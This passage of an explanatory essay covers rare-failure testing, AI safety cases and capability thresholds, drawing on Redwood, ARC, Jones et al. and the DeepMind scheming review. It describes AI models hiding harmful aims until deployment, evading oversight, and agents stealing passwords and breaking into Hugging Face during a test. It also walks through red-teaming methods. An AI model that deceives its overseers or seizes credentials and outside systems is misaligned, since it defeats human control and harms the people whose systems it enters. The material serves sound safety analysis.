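According to Corso and colleagues, the ideal simulator would generate only failures, in their natural proportions. Building one would require the knowledge the test is supposed to provide, so many methods start with a rough guess and improve it as results arrive. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a square without running into moving lava. The agent failed in about four of every 1,000 games. By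 learning which lava movements led to failures, the method reached a stable estimate after 552 games on average, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Traffic is much harder to test in this way than a grid world. A crash may depend on a long series of moves by several vehicles, and the weight of a drive is the product of the weights of every move the tester has altered. If the tester alters thousands of moves, the weights vary so much that a few drives dominate the estimate. The solution is to alter only the few moves that matter, which the tester must first identify.

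Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a paper published in *Nature* in 2023, trained a neural network to choose those moves. They call a situation uncritical if no available action would change the expected outcome. This is close to the idea behind the action-value measures for learned agents, but here the actions belong to the surrounding traffic. In practice, they used a rough upper estimate of the chance that the car under test would crash within about a second. The method works as follows:

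1. Simulate ordinary traffic, using models fitted to recordings of real drivers.
2. Remove the uncritical moments from the training data and connect the critical ones directly, so that the outcome of a drive affects only what the network learns about moments that could have changed it.
3. Train the network to decide how likely the most dangerous nearby vehicle should be to make a hostile move, such as cutting in. All other behaviour stays natural.
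4. Test the car in this traffic, and weight each crash by how likely the same drive would have been in ordinary traffic.

In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and hit the car. The simulator updated every tenth of a second, so 28 uncritical steps separated the two moves. An ordinary learning algorithm has to trace the crash back through all of them, while the dense version connects the second move directly to the first.

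In a separate exercise, where the network's only task was to cause crashes, this editing removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same task. Feng and colleagues prove that leaving out truly uncritical moments does not bias the learning and reduces random noise roughly in proportion to the share removed.

They then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 per cent.

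| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with dense learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

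In the track tests, a real car drove among simulated vehicles. The speed-ups were far larger than in simulation, but the researchers had simplified the traffic models because the full version would still have needed about 10,000 laps. The speed-ups in simulation, of one or two thousand times, are a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

This method's estimates are unbiased only relative to the simulator. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated crash rate will be wrong however many tests the researchers run. The study varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but mostly left out weather and other hazards. On the tracks, the car received the positions of the simulated vehicles by radio, so the tests gave little evidence of whether its cameras and sensors would have detected a real one.

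The method can also miss dangers that are peculiar to one car. Testers need a model of how the car will react to decide which moments are critical. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning*, note that an earlier method may underestimate the crash rate if the real car is unsafe in situations that the model handles well, because the tests will rarely include those situations. They use several models and give more weight to those that turn out to resemble the car. In simulated overtaking, this needed fewer tests than either ordinary traffic or the earlier method. A weakness that none of the models shares would still get few tests.

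### Redwood's injury filter

A language model can receive almost any text, and nobody can reliably estimate how often it will receive each kind. One alternative to relying on such estimates is to have people search for failures directly and train the system on the ones they find.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Christiano suggested the project, which applied an approach similar to his hardening loop. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced a new injury to a character. The researchers treated each injury that got through as a catastrophe, although injuries in stories do no harm.

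The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that described an injury but received a low danger score. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. After each round, they added the new examples to the training data and trained a new classifier.

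The training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The remaining failures also seemed less blatant. In a small sample of failures from each classifier, the worst for the original was a passage in which one character reminds another that he has only one hand left. The worst for the final classifier was one in which a woman who has died meets her father in the afterlife, which only implies that he is dead too. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found failures involving direct injuries that the contractors had missed.

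The training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. The researchers collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. This low miss rate came largely from a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless passages. The first model could keep writing new sentences until one passed, and readers liked the results about as much as unfiltered ones.

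Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped to make failures many times rarer, but the test could not have detected a modest improvement. The intermediate classifiers missed two or three injuries each. Reliably telling those miss rates apart with separate samples would take roughly 100,000 injurious passages for each classifier. At the natural frequency of injuries, people would have to label about four million passages to find that many.

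Ziegler relates the two measurements to two ways a powerful AI system with hidden aims might fail. It might wait for a clear sign that training was over before misbehaving. Attacks try to imitate such signs. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that the failure would probably never show up in training but eventually would in long use. The Redwood experiment made some progress against the first kind of failure but could hardly measure the second.

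### Estimating a risk that sampling never finds

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to measure the second kind without ever seeing it happen. The proposal uses the example of a powerful AI system that suggests engineering designs and must never suggest one that causes large-scale harm. It has three parts:

- *M*, the model, which turns a project description *x* into a suggested action *M*(*x*);
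- *D*, the distribution of project descriptions;
- *C*, a catastrophe detector, which returns 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 if not.

The aim is to estimate the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 when *x* comes from *D*. If this is one in a trillion, a billion samples will almost certainly return nothing but zeros. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate it from the structure of the network instead. Suppose the detector fires only if an action scores too high on 20 separate scales, and researchers find the feature inside the model that drives each one. If each feature is active for one input in 100, and they are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is

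(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

The chance that all 20 features activate together depends heavily on whether they are independent, as it did for the shop's filter and reviewer. If the same inputs activated all 20, the chance would be one in 100.

A simple version of the method describes the typical spread of activations in the network's first layer, uses it to calculate the spread in the second, and continues layer by layer to the end. The proposal gives an example where this fails. The first layer of a network calculates some complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second layer calculates the same property again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. But the simple method doesn't preserve how the first answer depends on the input, so it treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50 per cent chance that they agree.

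When the Alignment Research Center published the proposal, the proposed methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. The center argues that rough estimates could still be useful. A model that hid harmful intentions during testing would probably still slip up, perhaps once in a trillion inputs. A harmless model would almost never produce a catastrophic design by accident, because such designs are complicated. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 might therefore still distinguish the two.

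This argument needs a good detector, and nobody yet knows how to build one. The proposal suggests a weaker but trusted AI system, which would get extra time, question the stronger model about its design and run its own experiments. A much more capable model might still find a harmful action that the detector could not recognise, and the estimated risk would then be close to zero. The detector might also flag harmless actions more often than a deceptive model made mistakes, which would hide the difference between deceptive models and others.

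### Forecasting the worst query

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may still comply on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even when every answer in the test was safe, because a query with a probability of one in 10,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion.

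As the number of queries grows, the worst of them tends to become more dangerous, and Jones and colleagues found that it often does so in a regular way. Their forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
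4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the result back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Because the line is straight, −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it shrinks by a third.

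| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from up to 1,000 of the requests and compared them with results for as many as 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases across all settings, and in 86 per cent when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low matter most, because they can lead a developer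 to release an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

If a developer would accept a risk of one in 1,000 and the forecast is one in 3,000, a tenfold margin of error means the true risk could easily be too high. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same dangerous information. A smaller test sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In that test, the method was correct 75 per cent of the time in predicting whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

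Small risks also add up over many queries, as they do over many rounds in Plaut and colleagues' model. If each of a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, at least one bad answer is almost certain. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a harmful option in multiple-choice questions, such as one that gave it more power or kept it from being switched off. They varied the instructions that a company might give the model, and their forecasts were again better than the simpler method's. But a model's answers to artificial questions may not match what it does as an agent.

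Forecasts can also direct testing effort. In one experiment, a tester with a fixed budget could generate attacks with either a cheap model or one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per attack. Following the forecast led to the better choice 63 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 54 per cent from always using the model that was more often the better choice. When the choice made a large difference, the forecast was correct 79 per cent of the time.

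The largest extrapolation in the study was about a thousandfold. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation, which nobody can check directly before release. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but ten points from a small test may not show whether it does. They suggest updating the forecast during use, using real queries to check whether the worst cases are becoming more dangerous as predicted.

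### Situations that get no tests

All these methods save effort by relying on prior assumptions about where failures are likely to come from. A traffic simulator without pedestrians cannot test how a car responds to them. A catastrophe detector built to recognise dangerous machines may miss a design that would bankrupt a city. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in use will resemble those in the test, but attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, and customers find new uses for a product.

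The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the search for failures by adding random noise to the inputs, or by having other AI systems invent more realistic dangerous ones. Noise would eventually produce any possible input, but most of the failures it found might never occur in practice. Developers can also use an algorithm to search for inputs that make a model fail. Jones and colleagues warn that this can find failures too rare to matter and still miss common ones, if the algorithm searches in the wrong place.

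Gathering evidence from ordinary use is slow, but nobody has to list the dangers first, because the rule of three covers every cause of failure that can occur in that use, including causes nobody has thought of. The shop could therefore combine this evidence with its simulator results. The simulator might show that mislabelled databases cause a deletion once in ten million conversations. A clean year of real conversations would put the upper bound on deletions from all causes at one in 400,000, which is 25 times higher. More simulated tests of the labelling problem would not lower that bound, and lowering it to one in ten million through real use would take 25 clean years. If the shop cannot wait that long, it would do better to keep separate backups, which reduce the loss from a deletion whatever its cause.

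## Judging the criticality of general-purpose models

The shop can list the ways its agent might delete the live database because it knows which database, tools and staff are involved. The company that trained the underlying model knows none of this. Other customers may connect the same model to hospital records, a power company's control room or nothing, and each faces different hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby locate the difficulty by going through the usual steps of safety engineering. The first five steps, from describing the system's environment to checking that the safety requirements cover the hazards, need a known application, so the maker of a general-purpose model cannot complete them. The later steps, specification and verification, are hard for any learned system. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave the first five steps to the companies that build applications and ask which general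 claims about the model would help those companies most.

According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, frontier developers do not currently provide a safety case for the model as a component, though customers would benefit from having one, which they could build into their own safety cases.

### Choosing which uses to assess

A developer that cannot list every use of a model can still assess some of them. One option is to assume the worst case of hostile users, hazardous applications and catastrophic consequences. Writing for a November 2024 conference, Bloomfield and Rushby found that the commitments companies had made at that year's AI summit in Seoul took this approach without explaining how the scenarios were chosen. Studies that started from healthcare, law or education had found different hazards, such as unfair treatment. Bloomfield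 and Rushby recommend also taking representative uses through the whole engineering sequence, partly because only a detailed example shows whether a proposed safeguard would work.

Nuclear engineers choose worst cases more systematically, by defining design-basis events. These are the most severe events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might hit the reactor building. Security specialists similarly define design-basis threats. For the shop's agent, such events and threats might include a mislabelled database, a hidden command in a customer's message and a thief with an employee's password.

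Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be hard to list enough events to cover an AI system's uses. Another problem is that passing the hardest test does not guarantee that a language model will pass easier ones. A model that resists an expert's elaborate attack may still comply with a clumsy request in another language. For a sea wall, by contrast, a single severe event can stand for all the milder ones, because a wall that holds back a 15-metre wave will also hold back a five-metre one.

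Plants also need some protection against events outside the design basis, including events that engineers dismissed as incredible or that nobody imagined. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this much harder than protecting against events within the design basis.

### How confident an approver must be

An assessment should include both how safe the system is and how confident the assessor is in that judgment. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty, and whether that is good enough depends on what happens if they are wrong.

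Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a system is safe, and that an unsafe system is certain to cause a loss. With good backups, the shop would lose 60,000 dollars, so the expected loss is 3,000 dollars. If the loss were one billion dollars, the expected loss would be 50 million dollars at the same level of confidence. To reduce it to 3,000 dollars, the assessor could accept only a three-in-a-million chance that the system is unsafe.

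Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, give very low confidence. They suggest adding simple guards or a second component that works differently, but in 2024 they found no company policy that mentioned such measures. They compared the policies' main approach, adjusting the model itself, to a fox guarding a henhouse.

The required confidence also depends on how soon anyone would notice a bad approval and whether they could undo it. In an invented example, a flaw in a new model causes 100,000 dollars of damage a day, and the developer discovers it after 20 days. If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it the next day, and the total damage is 2.1 million dollars. If the developer has published the weights and other people keep running their copies for another two years, the damage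 reaches 75 million dollars. A mistaken decision to publish is therefore about 36 times as costly, even though the model and the flaw are the same.

Withdrawing a system may not end the harm it causes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* describes an imagined robot maker that lets an AI agent write code for its products. The company could switch off a misbehaving agent, but the agent's code would still be running in robots that had already shipped.

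The paper recommends gradual deployment where possible, so that each decision improves understanding before the next. In the invented example, releasing the model to 1 per cent of customers would cut the damage to 21,000 dollars if the developer still took 20 days to notice the flaw. But if the developer noticed the flaw only after a certain number of complaints, the trial would take 100 times as long to reveal it and would do about as much damage as a full release. A small trial therefore needs closer monitoring than a full release.

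### What triggers stronger safeguards

Developers have mostly avoided the problem of unknown uses by grading models on capability. They promise stronger safeguards against theft and misuse once tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold. Stelling and colleagues describe how the main policies differed in the versions they assessed.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
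| Levels | High and Critical | Usually one critical level for each danger | Numbered AI Safety Levels |
| Security against theft | Detailed for High, not for Critical | A recommended security level for each threshold, with reasons | Detailed for level 2, general aims for level 3, undefined for level 4 |
| Safeguards against misuse | Possible measures: resisting manipulation, monitoring use, vetting users | A list of measures it "may" use | Level 3: attackers must be highly unlikely to get substantial help consistently; level 4 undefined |
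| If safeguards are not ready | Halt further development at Critical | No clear, binding promise to halt | Pause training of more capable models; withdraw a released model as a last resort |

Some triggers are fairly precise. OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI is a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Many others depend on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which leave the developer to decide how much help is meaningful. OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to consider whether competitors had already released models with similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This makes sense if one more model adds little danger, but it could let the whole industry lower its standards.

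These policies change quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its policy shown in the table. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its policy and that its new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and required stronger safeguards.

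The threshold worked in that it prompted a public classification and extra protection. But the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed did not explain in detail how to secure a Critical model, and OpenAI was revising its rules just as a model approached the top level. Experience may well have shown that the old rules needed changing, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened promise unless the company publishes each change and the reason for it.

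### Why a capability level is not an integrity level

Feakins and colleagues see capability levels as a possible counterpart to the integrity levels that engineers assign to safety functions. Both link a grade to a set of precautions, but they differ in what the grade measures and how engineers determine it.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises dangerously once a year, and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 1,000 years. The emergency shutdown may then fail at most once in 1,000 uses, which corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 3 in the IEC 61508 standard. The level depends on the hazard, how often it arises and how much risk is tolerable.

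A similar calculation for a language model would start with the number of people who try to misuse it. If 1,000 people a year sought help with a weapon, and society would tolerate one success in 100 years, the safeguards and all other obstacles combined could let through only one attempt in 100,000. Developers do not derive their levels this way. Stelling and colleagues found no company with a substantial measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum share of manipulation attempts that may succeed.

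A capability level also does not reflect which tools and systems a particular copy of a model can use. OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". If the shop used one copy to draft replies for a clerk and another to manage the live database, both would have the same level. An older model below every threshold could still delete the database if the shop gave it the password.

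The policies also cover only certain dangers. Nearly all the companies scored zero on having a way to discover new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10 per cent. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's argument about scheming note that the company's policy covers misuse, misalignment and AI that speeds up AI research, but not ordinary mistakes, although DeepMind's researchers list mistakes as a source of risk.

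OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes more account of where a model is used, though it still does not grade each customer's use. It organises safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

### How much risk the policies accept

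Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's policy 34 per cent overall, OpenAI's 33 and DeepMind's 20. The median across the twelve companies was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54. Low scores are unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience. The ranking also depends on what the evaluators reward. Meta scored slightly higher than DeepMind here because its written commitments were more explicit, while a broader assessment of safety practices gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

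More importantly for criticality, no company expressed acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity, or documented a process for choosing its limit. OpenAI, for example, gave a figure for severe harm but set no limit on how likely such harm could be. No company showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. Without that limit, nobody can check whether the protection required at a given level is enough.

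Engineering alone cannot set the limit on tolerable risk. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgment that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of deaths caused by human drivers. In the UK, a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks are tolerable. DeepMind's view is that society should decide which harms are severe, and this would be easier to act on if AI had a comparable process.

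### The outside review of DeepMind's argument

In 2025, DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share, only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had a basic awareness of its own situation. The company tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on simplified tasks and concluded that the model lacked these abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six reviewers examined this argument over three months and had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the argument separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then traced routes to harm, looked for counterexamples and wrote three opposing arguments.

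The reviewers' high ratings for severity, exposure and limited controllability rested on several assumptions. DeepMind had said the model was for "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which had about 185,000 employees. The reviewers judged exposure substantial in either case, because DeepMind alone develops technology with worldwide effects. They also found too little detail about human oversight to assume that it would stop a covert model.

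The reviewers argue that a similar combination in the car or aircraft industry would require formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, independent lines of evidence, rigorous verification and an independent assessment. DeepMind had published three informal descriptions of how sabotage might happen, but no risk target, criticality grade or estimate of the remaining risk. The reviewers concluded that this was not rigorous enough for the level of criticality.

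Criticality determines how strong the proof of a claim must be, so it should be judged by what would happen if the claim were false. The reviewers' low rating for controllability is therefore not circular, even though they assumed a scheming model and DeepMind was arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme. The rating does not make DeepMind's claim less likely to be true, and the reviewers did not show that the model could scheme.

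They criticized the evidence more directly. They described the system around the model as eleven components, including its memory, tools, permissions, monitors and human reviewers, and found that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

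Some of the routes to harm that the reviewers described required no stealth or awareness. In one, a safety researcher tests an agent in a badly configured environment, with a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects passwords and establishes itself on an outside system. Three months after the review appeared in April 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. That incident isn't evidence of Gemini's abilities, because it involved another company's models, but it makes this kind of route hard to dismiss.

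DeepMind had already raised some of the same doubts. It acknowledged that its tests might be too difficult or too specific, that it had few human results for comparison, and that a model might evade oversight by acting faster than people. It still expected the argument to hold in the near future. DeepMind's safety policy also calls its misalignment levels exploratory and gives no criteria for acceptable risk at those levels.

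The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to approve the model or had published it as research. They applied the standard for an approval decision, which would be too strict for a research paper. DeepMind may also have had a hazard analysis that it did not publish. Some objections concerned the argument's format, which the reviewers judged by a method that one of them, Bloomfield, had developed with Rushby. The objections about untested components do not depend on the format.

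The reviewers say the gap "reflects the current state of the field" and is not unique to DeepMind. DeepMind had published enough for outsiders to find the weaknesses, and a more secretive company would have escaped this criticism. Time is also a constraint, because DeepMind expected its argument to cover immediate successors for about four months. A three-month review that began on publication day would have left one month to use the results.

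### Grading the model or grading its use

The review gives good reason to borrow at least the questions behind engineering grades. Asking who would use Gemini, what it could reach and who could stop it exposed gaps that the capability tests had not addressed. Common grades would also make companies easier to compare. Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards to define what each level requires, as ISO 26262 does for cars, so that the requirements no longer depend on each company's voluntary policy.

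There are long-standing doubts about integrity levels even in traditional engineering, and general-purpose models add to them. If assessors assume the worst possible use, nearly every advanced model will receive the top grade, and the grades will no longer help in deciding where to spend effort. Feakins and colleagues note that even a tiny chance of human extinction could make the severity effectively infinite. British safety law requires companies to reduce extreme risks until the effort of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but someone still has to judge what is disproportionate.

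Using numbers can also make a judgement look better founded than it is. In the weapons example, the safeguards could let through at most one attempt in 100,000 if there were 1,000 attempts a year. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from ten to 10,000, the limit would range from one in 1,000 to one in a million. Any grade calculated from these figures would be little more than a guess, and a new tool or a new version of the model could soon make it outdated.

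These objections apply much more strongly to grading a model once, when training ends, than to grading a particular use. The shop knows its agent's permissions and how much harm a deletion would do, and it can repeat the assessment whenever either changes. A developer knows, or can find out, which of its employees use a new model and what the model can reach on the company's network. Not knowing who its customers will be therefore doesn't justify leaving internal use ungraded, and internal use is what DeepMind's argument covered.

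The most workable arrangement would combine the two kinds of grade. Capability tests would indicate how much damage a model could do with powerful tools. Each company that deployed the model would then grade its own use by severity, exposure and controllability, using the developer's evidence about the model's known weaknesses. Like the military's software index, this grade would not need a failure rate.

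Some uses would need hardly any evidence about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a nuclear power station cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. They consider this a much stronger argument than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. The shop could make a similar argument if it removed every way for its agent to delete records. It would no longer have to predict what a new version of the model might do with that ability, but it would still have to check that no forgotten password still allowed deletions.
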